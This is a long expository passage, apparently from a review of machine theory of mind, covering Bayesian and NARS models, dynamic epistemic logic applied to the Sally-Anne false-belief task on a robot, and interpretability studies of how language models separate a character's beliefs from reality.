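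The birds take turns because neither can sing and listen at once. To sing, a bird has to predict that its vocal muscles are moving before they move. If it gave full weight to the evidence that they are still, it would correct the prediction and stay silent. It therefore gives less weight to its senses while singing. In the companion paper *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, each bird sings for two seconds and listens for two, and gives what it hears about 55 times as much weight when listening as when singing.

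The birds start with random expectations. *A World Unto Itself* describes how their songs diverge when they are too far apart to hear each other. When they can hear each other, their internal states synchronise and they produce one continuous song between them. Either bird's internal state is then a good guide to the other's.

This simulation used two identical birds, and the researchers set the two-second turns, so it doesn't prove anything about minds in general. A review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* repeats the book's description of such synchrony as "a primitive kind of theory of mind". The word "primitive" is fair, because the song has no label for the singer, and self and other differ only in how much weight a bird gives its senses at the time. The birds succeed by coming to agree on a single shared narrative, but such a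 narrative can't hold the two conflicting beliefs about the marble that an observer has to keep for as long as Sally is wrong.

### Where the candidate beliefs come from

Gurney and Marsella object that Bayesian accounts generally take beliefs as given. In their view, inverse planning identifies which of several beliefs best fits an action, but doesn't explain how someone would come to hold any of them. It gives agents false beliefs by restricting what they can see, and leaves out what they have heard, from whom, and whether they trust the source.

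The first part of this objection is too strong as a description of the 2017 food-truck model, which derives the student's later beliefs from what he sees and his earlier beliefs. The objection does apply to his initial beliefs, which the researchers took from a fixed grid.

A defender of the Bayesian approach can treat testimony as another kind of observation. In Gurney and Marsella's example, Sam reads "chocolate" on a bag after a trusted friend has said it contains popcorn. Suppose Sam starts undecided and thinks that labels are right 95% of the time and the friend 99% of the time. The probability of popcorn is then (0.99 × 0.05) ÷ (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), or 0.84. An observer who knows what Sam has read and heard, and how far Sam trusts each source, can calculate this probability for Sam.

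The order in which Sam receives the two pieces of information doesn't affect this result, provided that they are independent and nobody changes the contents of the bag. Gurney and Marsella hold that order matters as well as content. If people do give extra weight to what they heard first or last, an observer who assumes that Sam is a perfect Bayesian will sometimes get Sam's belief wrong. The observer would need a model of how people actually form beliefs, which Bayes' rule doesn't provide.

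Bayes' rule also doesn't provide the hypotheses. AutoToM gets them from a language model, which sometimes proposes irrelevant ones. Meulemans and colleagues include every computable universe, which makes their agent impossible to build. Gurney and Marsella's method also has to generate candidate explanations. It scores each one from 0 to 1 for how well it explains the behaviour and stops when its overall confidence is high enough. To calculate confidence, their reference implementation subtracts each score from 1, multiplies the results together, and subtracts the product from 1. Two rival explanations that each score 0.6 therefore give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Gurney and Marsella point out that this measures confidence that the behaviour makes sense, not that the chosen explanation is right. If the two explanations start out equally probable and fit equally well, Bayes' rule gives each a probability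 of 0.5.

Gurney and Marsella suggest that the beliefs their method produces could serve as input to Bayesian inference about goals. However, their method returns only the best-scoring candidate. If it passed on only one of two equally good explanations of what Sam believes, the Bayesian stage would treat an arbitrary choice as certain and could become confident about the wrong goal. A combined system would have to pass on the other explanations too, each with its probability.

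## Storing knowledge about self and others in one representation

A machine can store what it infers about another agent's beliefs separately from its own. The robot Leonardo keeps a second belief system for the person it is watching, and Polyscheme uses a separate world. Two other designs represent self and others together. The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) expresses all its knowledge in one language, where the system itself is just another term. Dynamic epistemic logic represents every agent's beliefs in a single structure of possible worlds.

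Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has worked on NARS since the early 1990s. In *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (2025), he describes the essence of intelligence as adapting to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system can never be certain of anything, so it must be able to revise every belief it forms.

### The same statement with a different term

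Narsese, the language of NARS, builds statements from terms and an arrow. For example, "robin → bird" means that a robin is a kind of bird. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, fit actions into the same pattern:

({SELF} × {door_1}) → open

({John} × {door_1}) → open

The first statement means that the system opens the door, and the second means that John does. In both, the arrow classifies the pair on the left as a case of opening. Only the name of the agent differs, so an inference rule that applies to one statement also applies to the other.

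The system treats the two statements differently when they become goals. If the goal is for SELF to open the door, the system can run code that opens it, but it has no code for opening the door as John. SELF is therefore the label connected to the system's own actions, which is the kind of label Perry's messy shopper needed.

NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. If *w*⁺ is the amount of positive evidence for a statement and *w* is the total amount of evidence, then:

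frequency = *w*⁺ ÷ *w*

confidence = *w* ÷ (*w* + 1)

One unit of evidence gives a confidence of 0.5, four units give 0.8 and nine give 0.9, but confidence never reaches 1. The 1 in the formula is a default, and a larger number would make confidence grow more slowly.

If John has come through a door nine times and closed it behind him six times, the statement "John closes doors" has a frequency of 0.67 and a confidence of 0.9. If he had come through only once and closed it, the frequency would be 1 and the confidence 0.5. A probability of 0.67 alone wouldn't show how many visits it was based on.

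### Michael's car

Wang and colleagues' example of learning from another agent starts with two typed sentences, "Michael sells a car" and "Michael gets rich". NARS replaces Michael with a variable and derives a general statement:

(*x* sells a car) ⇒ (afterwards, *x* is rich)

This statement has a frequency of 1.00 and a confidence of 0.31. The user then gives NARS the goal of being rich. NARS substitutes SELF for *x*, works backwards from that goal, and derives the goal of selling a car, with a confidence of 0.28.

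The confidence is low because NARS caps the confidence of a generalisation from one case at 0.5, the value for a single unit of evidence, and 0.31 corresponds to about 0.45 units. If NARS then observed a second seller who stayed poor, with equally strong evidence, it would pool the two cases. The frequency would fall to 0.5 and the confidence would rise to 0.47. Wang and colleagues accept that the system often mistakes a sequence of events for a cause, and they rely on later evidence like this to correct it.

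The paper describes the inference as imitation by analogy. It goes from the other agent to oneself, the opposite direction from simulation. Because self and others are represented in one format, the same substitution can run either way. But in this example, NARS only records what Michael did and what happened next. This isn't mindreading, because NARS doesn't attribute to him a wish to be rich or a belief that selling the car would make him rich.

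### What SELF starts with

When NARS first runs, its concept SELF consists of the operations that the system's designers built in, including those for sensing. Wang and colleagues summarise this as "*I* am whatever I can do and feel". The concept then grows with experience. In one example, the system receives the sentences "I am a robot" and "I pick up trash". When it is asked for two things that characterise it, it answers that it is a robot who picks up trash, with a confidence of 0.81.

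NARS records events in its own reasoning in the same format. If the question of whether cats are animals becomes important enough, the system stores the statement that SELF wonders about it, and can later use that statement to answer "What am I?" Its knowledge of itself is therefore incomplete and open to revision, like its knowledge of John. Polyscheme, by contrast, introspects by looking up its own beliefs with their full certainty.

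Wang and colleagues expect SELF to come to include what the system is made of, what it looks like and its position in society, but they don't assume it will settle on a "true self". In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang holds that "I" extends to whatever the system's operations can reach and manage, which can include things outside its body. Wang uses this to explain why a familiar tool often feels like part of the body and a malfunctioning organ may not.

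Experience can't change NARS's grammar (Narsese), its rules of inference, its basic routines for managing memory and choosing what to think about, or the set of operations that act on its own reasoning. SELF is also a reserved word with a built-in link to the system's operations, so NARS doesn't have to learn which term stands for itself, though it can learn almost anything about who it is.

Other researchers have since used NARS to model social self-awareness, following a theory by the psychologist Michael Tomasello. They assume an agent that can already sense, move and apply common sense to physical objects. The agent first builds a "core self" by interacting with the physical world. It then develops social self-awareness by drawing analogies between itself and others and by using recursive reasoning, in which one agent thinks about what another is thinking.

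### Slow learning and few tests

One objection to NARS is that it learns slowly. If each new car seller adds 0.45 units of evidence, the system needs about twenty sellers to reach a confidence of 0.9. It also has to learn when each operation is useful and what results it produces.

Its defenders can reply that most knowledge needn't come this way. A typed sentence gets a default confidence of 0.9, equivalent to nine units of evidence, and designers can supply innate beliefs. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the system starts with the rule that whatever hurts it also frightens it, so a single encounter with a wolf is enough to produce fear. The neural network ToMnet needed millions of examples to learn to infer goals, whereas NARS can derive a goal from one observation, though this means it may imitate an accident.

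The lack of tests is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the self-related functions on a few short dialogues in Narsese and said the work was at an early stage. Research on the logic continues. In 2025, Wang published a second edition of the book that defines it, and *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) reconsiders how the logic handles goals. *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* (2025) proposes a way for NARS to learn to relate symbols flexibly, as people do when they use language, but describes this as a theoretical approach.

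*Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists applications of NARS that include warning drivers of collisions and detecting anomalies in city data. Because NARS uses one set of rules for everything, success in these areas is some evidence that the rules work, but not that they work for other people's beliefs, which don't allow the substitutions that worked for Michael's car.

### Why beliefs resist substitution

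Suppose the marble is Anne's birthday present and Sally doesn't know this. If Anne picks up the marble, she picks up her birthday present, whatever anyone thinks. But Sally can believe that the marble is in the basket without believing that Anne's birthday present is in the basket. Using a different name for the same thing keeps a report of an action true but can make a report of a belief false.

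Philosophers call this opacity. In a wider sense, the term also covers why Sally is wrong about where the marble is. She doesn't come to believe it's in the box just because it is there, or because Anne knows it is.

Logicians have a compact way to write such reports. In the notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains, *K*ₐφ means that agent *a* knows that φ, and *B*ₐφ means that *a* believes that φ. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* is the classic work in the field, pointed out that knowledge passes from one agent to another in a way that belief does not:

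*K*ₐ*K*_bφ → *K*ₐφ

If I know that you know something, then it is true, and I know it too. The corresponding principle for belief would be that if I believe you believe something, I believe it too (*B*ₐ*B*_bφ → *B*ₐφ). Bolander shows in *Seeing is Believing* that this principle would make it impossible to pass the false-belief task. A child who passes believes that the marble is not in the basket, but that Sally believes it is. Under the principle, the child would also have to believe that the marble is in the basket, and would therefore hold contradictory beliefs.

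The reverse principle, *B*ₐφ → *B*ₐ*B*_bφ, also fails. It would make the child attribute their own belief to Sally, so the child would think Sally believes both that the marble is in the basket and that it isn't. A system that stores everyone's beliefs in one format has to avoid both principles, because the first forces the altercentric error and the second forces the egocentric error.

Narsese, the formal language of NARS, can express what another agent knows or believes. To represent John's knowledge that soccer balls are round, NARS uses the whole statement "soccer balls are round" as a term inside a larger statement about John. It could store Sally's belief about the basket in the same way without adopting it.

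The inference rules still have to account for the difference. Suppose NARS sees Anne move the marble to the box and learns that Anne believes it is there. It might generalise, as it did with Michael, that everyone believes this once the marble has moved. Applying that rule to Sally would wrongly predict that she believes it too. Learning of Sally's mistake would lower the rule's frequency to about 0.5, but this would only leave the system uncertain about what anyone believes. It needs a more specific rule that anyone who *saw* the marble move believes it is in the box. The system can safely apply that rule to any agent, including SELF.

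One agent can replace another in a rule about beliefs if the rule takes account of what each has perceived. But replacing "the marble" with "Anne's birthday present" inside Sally's belief requires knowing that Sally considers them the same thing. None of Wang and colleagues' examples involves a false belief, so they don't show whether NARS would stay within these limits.

### Worlds and arrows

Dynamic epistemic logic builds opacity into its definition of belief. A model has three parts. *W* is a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. *V* specifies which facts hold in which worlds. *R*ᵢ is the accessibility relation of agent *i*, and *w R*ᵢ *v* means that in world *w*, agent *i* considers world *v* possible. This relation can be pictured as arrows between worlds, labelled with the agent's name. One world is marked as actual.

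The definition of belief is:

*B*ᵢφ is true in *w* if and only if φ is true in every world *v* such that *w R*ᵢ *v*

Sally believes that the marble is in the basket if it is there in every world her arrows lead to. If those worlds don't include the actual one, her belief can be false. To represent knowledge, logicians require every world to have an arrow back to itself, so nobody can know something false. The same arrows are enough to represent nested beliefs. Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket if it is there in every world reached by following one of Anne's arrows and then one of Sally's.

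The "dynamic" part describes how events change the model. An action is itself a small model, made up of events that might be happening and arrows for which of them each agent considers possible. To update, the logic pairs each world with each event that could happen in it. An agent's arrow leads from one pair to another only if the agent had an arrow between the two worlds and also has one between the two events:

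(*w*, *e*) *R*ᵢ′ (*v*, *f*) if and only if *w R*ᵢ *v* and *e Q*ᵢ *f*

Here *Q*ᵢ is agent *i*'s accessibility relation between events.

### Sally and Anne in two worlds

Bolander's formalisation of the story starts with one world, in which Sally is holding the marble and each woman sees the other. It then proceeds as follows.

| Event | Actual world | What Anne considers possible | What Sally considers possible |
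|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | Marble in basket | The actual world | The actual world |
| Sally leaves | Marble in basket, neither sees the other | The actual world | The actual world |
| Anne moves the marble | Marble in box | The actual world | A second world, with the marble in the basket |
| Sally returns | Marble in box, each sees the other | The actual world | The second world, where each also sees the other |

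Sally's false belief arises in the third row, where Anne moves the marble. This action is modeled as two possible events, "the marble moves to the box" and "nothing happens". Anne's arrow from the first event leads back to it, because she knows what she is doing. Sally's arrow leads from the first event to the second. Pairing the single existing world with each event gives two worlds, one with the marble in the box and one with it in the basket. Anne considers only the first possible, while Sally considers only the second possible.

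The finished model also represents what each agent believes about the other's beliefs. Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, because Anne's arrow from the actual world leads back to the actual world, and Sally's arrow leads from there to the second world, where the marble is in the basket. Anne's arrow from the second world leads back to the second world, so Sally believes that Anne also believes the marble is in the basket.

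Bolander's first attempt gave these answers, but it specified Sally's ignorance as part of Anne's action, so Sally would get a false belief even if she stayed in the room and watched the marble move. Bolander fixed this by making the arrows depend on the situation. The model now records who sees whom, and Sally's arrow goes to "nothing happens" only if she doesn't see Anne when the marble moves.

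This also makes the description of the action much smaller. A conditional action needs two events regardless of the number of agents, while an ordinary action that covers every combination of observers needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events for *n* agents, or 513 events for ten agents.

### A model without a first person

The definition of belief applies the same rule to every agent, whether the subscript stands for Sally, Anne or a robot that uses the logic. In *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021) turn this into a single procedure for taking the perspective of any agent, robot or human. The computer starts with the worlds that might be the actual one and replaces them with all the worlds that agent *i* considers possible from there. Repeating the step for agent *j* gives *j*'s view as *i* sees it.

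Bolander and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a robot to help find some glasses, which are in one of two boxes. If the robot looks into the first box while the person watches, the robot learns where the glasses are, and the person learns only that the robot knows. The goal is for the person to know, so if the person finds the glasses first, the robot can recognise that the job is done. A robot that couldn't take the person's perspective might still announce that the person is holding the glasses. Bolander and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier planners that keep a separate knowledge base for each agent and handle nested perspectives poorly.

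The planner represents agents' mental states as knowledge rather than belief, so an agent in its models can be ignorant but never wrong. It could represent that Sally doesn't know where the marble is, but not that she is mistaken about where it is.

When no agent is privileged, we also have to ask whose model this is. Aucher (2010), in *An Internal Version of Epistemic Logic*, calls the traditional approach "perfect external" because it assumes that the modeller stands outside the situation and knows everything about it. A robot isn't in that position, so Aucher develops an internal version in which the modeller is one of the agents.

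Even then, the programmers have to connect one agent's label to the robot's motors, as with the rescue robots. The logic can represent the robot and the person in exactly the same way because that connection is made outside the logic.

### Pepper and the coloured cubes

In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) implemented the logic on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Two cameras on tripods tracked three coloured cubes, three boxes with lids and the people in front of the robot. When someone moved a cube, entered or left, the software translated this into an action and updated the model.

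Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot, Pepper, took the roles of Sally and Anne in 25 trials. Pepper identified the false belief correctly every time. In most trials, however, the participants had to repeat at least one action that the robot had missed, usually because they had moved a cube so fast that the image blurred.

If the robot registers every event correctly, the right answer follows from the logic, as we can prove on paper. The 25 correct answers therefore add little to what we know about the reasoning. The trials tested the robot's perception, which often failed until people helped.

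Dissing and Bolander also devised a harder task with three people, A, B and C, and a red cube in box 1:

1. A leaves the room.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B now both believe, correctly, that the cube is in box 2. But A never saw B move it and thinks B believes it is in box 1, and B makes the same mistake about A. Pepper gave the right answers, although nobody had programmed it for this task.

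The robot Pepper can use what it has worked out to decide when to speak. If someone who has come for a cube already knows which box the cube is in, Pepper stays quiet. If they are wrong, Pepper tells them where the cube is. It also speaks up when a person reaches for a box that they wrongly believe contains a cube.

The standard model doesn't handle the next step, in which the person believes the robot. Suppose Anne truthfully tells Sally that the marble is in the box. The usual way to model a truthful announcement is to delete every world in which it is false. This deletes the only world Sally considered possible, so her arrows no longer lead to any world. The model defines her beliefs as whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible. When there are none, every statement meets this definition, so Sally believes everything, including contradictions.

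To fix this, the logic would have to rank worlds by how plausible an agent finds them, so that Sally could switch to a less plausible world when she learned she was wrong. Such "plausibility models" exist, and Dissing and Bolander planned to use them. These models would also help with another limitation. The 2020 system treats the robot's own beliefs as always correct, so it cannot represent that Pepper missed a cube.

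### Perfect reasoners

The definition of belief also implies that agents believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs. If statement A implies statement B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so anyone who believes A also believes B. Someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic therefore believes every theorem. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Towards a logical formalisation of Theory of Mind*, add that the usual requirements on the arrows give agents complete insight into their own beliefs.

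This hardly matters for a robot that tracks cubes, because the consequences of a cube being in box 2 are obvious to everyone. It matters more when someone has the facts but hasn't put them together. A traveller may know when the train arrives and when the last bus leaves without noticing that the bus leaves first. A robot using this logic would assume the traveller already knew this, so it wouldn't mention it.

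Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada's more basic objection is that the model is too rich to be what people carry in their heads, since it contains every alternative that every agent considers possible. They propose storing very little and doing more work when a question comes up. Their model is a sequence of snapshots that record only where each object is and who sees what. To find out what Sally believes about the marble, the reasoner goes back to the latest snapshot in which she saw it:

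| Snapshot | Marble | Sally sees | Anne sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In Sally's hands | Anne, marble | Sally, marble |
| 2 | In the basket | Anne, marble | Sally, marble |
| 3 | In the basket | Neither | Marble |
| 4 | In the box | Neither | Marble |

Sally last saw the marble in snapshot 2, so she believes it is in the basket. Anne sees it in snapshot 4 and believes it is in the box. To work out what Anne thinks Sally believes, the reasoner uses the latest snapshot in which Anne saw Sally and Sally saw the marble, which is again snapshot 2.

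This method relies on a principle of inertia, that people keep a belief until they have a reason to change it. Torben Braüner had already used the principle in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013), which formalizes the child's reasoning in a way that is close to simulation. The reasoning starts with "imagining being Sally", and the logical proof contains an explicit step from one person's perspective to another's.

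Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada argue that their approach explains why people find nested beliefs harder, because the answer takes more searching. But in the Sally story, the simple question about Sally and the nested question about Anne's view of her both lead back to snapshot 2, and the nested question only adds a check that Anne could see Sally. The researchers fitted their logic to known findings and didn't test it on new ones. The logic also derives beliefs only from sight, so it would need an extension to cover lies or anything else people learn from each other.

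Another adjustment accounts for attention, because people can overlook something in plain view when they are busy, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023) describes a doctor on a rescue team who is so absorbed in treating a victim that she doesn't notice a fire. A robot that worked only from lines of sight would assume she had seen it. In the paper's logic, the robot can believe that she falsely believes there is no fire, and warn her.

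### Models that grow

Each action that some agents miss can add worlds to the model. Pepper's software copies every world twice for each action, changing one copy for the agents who saw the action and leaving the other unchanged for those who didn't. Dissing and Bolander represent the story of A, B and C as ten actions, so one initial world could become 1,024 (2¹⁰).

The number is much smaller in practice, because the software can discard any world that no chain of arrows connects to the actual one. When everybody sees an action, all the unaltered copies drop out. Only four worlds are left at the end of the story, and Pepper made its updates 50 times a second. But the software can discard fewer worlds when people miss more of what happens and differ more in what they don't know. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada's model avoids the doubling, since ten actions add only ten snapshots.

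A model can also keep the worlds without listing them. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) represents the model with logical formulas and works through the Sally story using only two basic facts, whether Sally is in the room and whether the marble is in the basket. The formulas can be short even when the list of worlds would be long, but this isn't guaranteed.

*Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) examines what makes reasoning about others' beliefs hard by treating the false-belief task as one case of a general problem called dynamic belief update. In this problem, a computer is given a starting model and a series of actions, and has to determine whether a statement about the agents' beliefs is true after those actions.

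Planning is harder than keeping track because the computer has to find the actions itself. Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen showed in 2011 that no program can always determine whether a plan exists if the logic is unrestricted. Researchers have since found restricted versions in which a program can always determine this, but these typically exclude actions that leave agents more uncertain than before. Most false-belief tasks can't be represented without such actions.

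## How language models keep a character's belief apart from the facts

In most of the machine designs so far, an engineer or a logician decided how the system would keep Sally's belief apart from the marble's real location. Nobody decides this for a language model, which learns to predict the next word of a text. Researchers have to find out by experiment how it answers questions about Sally and whether it has a general method.

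The strongest models make hardly any mistakes on the standard questions. Michal Kosinski found in 2024 that GPT-4 solved about as many newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn gave newer models the Sally story and a nested version of it. GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude got every question right and gave sound reasons.

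Another test checks for slight egocentric errors by asking the model how likely a character is to look for an object in each of four containers. The object is in a red container, but the character believes it is in a blue one. According to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put almost 100% on the blue container and nothing on the red one, whether or not the story revealed the real location. The older GPT-4o put about 77% on blue when the story revealed the location and 43% when it didn't. Knowing the truth tends to pull people's estimates towards it, so GPT-4o showed the opposite of the human bias.

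### The flower on the chest

Small changes to the stories still cause mistakes. Tomer Ullman showed this in 2023 with stories that look like false-belief tasks but contain no false belief. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. GPT-3.5 passed the original stories and failed many of the altered ones.

De Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's principles because newer models might have been trained on the originals. Claude scored 100% on ten of them when it reasoned at length before answering, and 70% on the same ten when it didn't. Either way, it scored zero on the other four. Two of these have see-through containers, and in the other two an object lies on top of something instead of inside it. R1 and Grok-3-mini also scored zero on all four, while GPT-5 scored 50% on the two with see-through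 containers and zero on the other two.

In one of the four, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude described this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu will look on the chest. The expected answer, that he will see the flower as soon as he comes in, is open to argument, since he might turn to the chest before noticing the flower. The mistakes about see-through containers are harder to defend.

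De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. But GPT-5 also accepts images, and the four-container test included an image version. A simpler explanation is that models have learned to expect a false belief in any story with this structure.

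Some results that de Haan and colleagues take from Hyunwoo Kim's research group fit the simpler explanation. On a reworded set of Sally-like stories, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly, but only 36% of the questions about characters whose beliefs were true. o3-mini at its highest effort setting scored 99.5% and 28.5%. A system that assumed every character was mistaken would produce this pattern. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. These models are now old, and o1 improved on true beliefs when it reasoned for longer, but the results show why a perfect false-belief score can mislead.

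Models also have more trouble with false beliefs than true ones when they have to act. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested models and people on planning and carrying out actions that would give someone a particular belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-sixth as high when that belief was false, though people also found false beliefs harder to produce. Results from games are better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to its opponents at rock-paper-scissors and outscored people.

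A model's answers alone can't show which method it uses, so researchers have also examined its internal numbers. The makers of GPT-5 and Claude don't provide access to these, so researchers study models that anyone can download. These models are less reliable. On one measure for false-belief stories in *OmniToM* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96.3, while the downloadable models Mistral-Small 24B and Gemma-3 27B scored 85.8 and 48.3. The "24B" means that the model has 24 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.

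### Probing, swapping and steering

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Dozens of layers revise these lists one after another. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then uses the activations at the last token to choose the next word.

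Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave Qwen2.5-3B short texts in which a cup, for example, is one colour in reality and another in a painting. The text then mentions the cup again without giving a colour. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each colour from the model's activations at that later mention. The probes were correct 96% of the time for the real colour and 94% for the painted one, compared with 25% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about both colours, but the probes can't show that the model uses it.

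Swapping tests whether particular activations in a model carry a piece of information. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. For example, one prompt might lead to "blue" and the other to "red". If copying a few activations from the second run into the first changes the answer from "blue" to "red", those activations carry the colour.

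Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction, often the average difference between two kinds of prompt. It needs a control, because a large push in almost any direction can change the answer. When Steele and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-3B with such a difference, the answer changed 48% of the time. Pushes of the same size in twenty random directions changed it between 16% and 58% of the time, so their direction did no better than chance.

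They succeeded with distributed alignment search, an algorithm that learns a subspace, or small set of directions, in the activations. Swapping only the part of the activations along those directions should change the answer as intended. Swapping along one random direction changed 58% of the answers, compared with 88% for one learned direction and all of them for four learned directions. The researchers tested the directions on examples they had not used in the search.

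### Beer, coffee and tea

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used swapping to trace how three models trained to follow instructions, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, answer questions about beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Bob believes is in each container, the model should answer "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup. The models got between 88% and 96% of such questions right.

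Language models keep a character's belief apart from the facts by tracking order. The model gives Bob a label that means "first person", the bottle one that means "first object", and the beer one that means "first drink". Carla, the cup and the coffee get the corresponding labels for "second". At the word "beer", the model stores the labels for Bob and the bottle next to the label for the drink, which binds the three together.

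When the question arrives, copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle move to the last token. Attention heads there find the earlier token with matching labels and bring back the label "first drink". A second search uses that label to fetch the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each search a lookback. It relies on the ordinary rule by which an attention head decides how much to take from an earlier token:

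attention to the earlier token ∝ exp(*q* · *k* ÷ √*d*)

Here *q* is a list of numbers that the head computes at the later token, *k* is one it computes at the earlier token, and *d* is their length. The product *q* · *k* is large when the two lists match, so a label at the last token can act as a pointer to the place where the model stored the same label.

The best evidence for this account comes from copying activations between two prompts in Llama-3-70B, which can produce an answer that neither prompt would produce by itself. In one pair, the right answer to the first prompt was "coffee", the second drink in its story. The second prompt's story had new drinks in a different order, and its right answer was "tea", the first drink. Copying the last token's activations from the second prompt into the first after layer 56 changed "coffee" to "tea", as one would expect if the model had already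 fetched the word. But copying them from between layers 34 and 52 changed "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the first story, because at that stage the last token held only the label "first drink".

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, he should also know that the cup contains coffee. The model then uses a third lookback. It creates a label for the sentence about who sees whom, then uses that label at later tokens to retrieve something about Carla, so it can use her action to answer questions about Bob. Because each story had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what the model retrieves.

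This is close to Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada's proposal that a reasoner should store little and infer the rest when a question comes up. But the prompts told the model that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, so the experiments show how the model applies this principle, not whether it would use it unprompted. Also, nobody in the basic stories has a false belief. Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism on BigToM, whose stories are more varied, but the basic stories can't show how a model handles a belief that contradicts the facts.

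### One slot for belief and fact

The companion paper to the study of paintings deals with that conflict. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used three kinds of very short text, always with a colour as the answer:

| Text | Continuation | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. | Carol thinks the cup is … | Blue |
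| Anna believes the cup is blue. | Anna thinks the cup is … | Blue |
| Anna believes the cup is blue, but in reality it is red. | Anna thinks the cup is … | Blue |
| The same | In fact the cup is … | Red |

The clauses are in random order, so a model that repeats the last colour will often be wrong. The first and third kinds of text mention two colours, so a model can't succeed by copying the only one. The swapping experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Models without instruction training needed a few worked examples in the prompt to answer both the belief and reality questions reliably.

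The researchers searched at the colour word for a subspace that controls the answer to the belief question. They then swapped along the same subspace while asking about reality. The swap moved the answer about reality 89% to 95% as strongly as the answer about belief. It should have had little effect if the model kept beliefs and facts in separate stores. In OLMo-2, the average across both directions, belief to reality and reality to belief, was 87%. The result held at five depths in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the figure was 94% in the 14-billion-parameter model when materials replaced colours.

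Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot. It supplies the answer and holds "blue" without marking whether that is the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour. One Qwen model still recorded this difference at the colour word, outside the value slot. A probe could tell perfectly whether a colour came from a belief clause or a reality clause.

### The router

The model must therefore choose between the two colours somewhere else, and Steele and colleagues found that it does so at the end of the question, using what they call a router. Suppose the text says that the cup is really red but Anna believes it is blue, and then continues "The cup is …". The models usually answer "red". The researchers took a small part of the activations from a different text, in which someone believes that another object is green, and put it into the last token of the question about the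 cup. The answer changed to "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, whereas it should have changed to "green" if that part carried a colour. This happened in every case, and so did the reverse change, from the believed colour to the real one.

Belief and reality have separate routers. When the researchers used the belief router to change an answer to the real colour, or the reality router to change an answer to the believed colour, they got at most 28% of the normal effect in any model, and almost none in Mistral and OLMo-2. A router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in the one model they tested, so it does not respond only to one verb.

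An algorithm that searches thousands of numbers for something that changes a model's answer may find something the model never uses. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that any network can appear to carry out any procedure if the search may use any mathematical transformation. Steele and colleagues allowed only simple linear subspaces and compared each with random ones. They also removed the router from an ordinary run without swapping anything in, and OLMo-2's accuracy on the belief question fell from 96% to 0%. When they removed the reality router, accuracy on the reality question fell from 100% to 2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

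The removal test makes it likely that the models use these routers, but other checks had mixed results. Inserting the belief component into a question that the model already answered with the believed colour should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of Qwen's answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also met the accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of test items, although the slot result was stable across all five. The 14-billion-parameter model met them on all five.

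### Told or worked out

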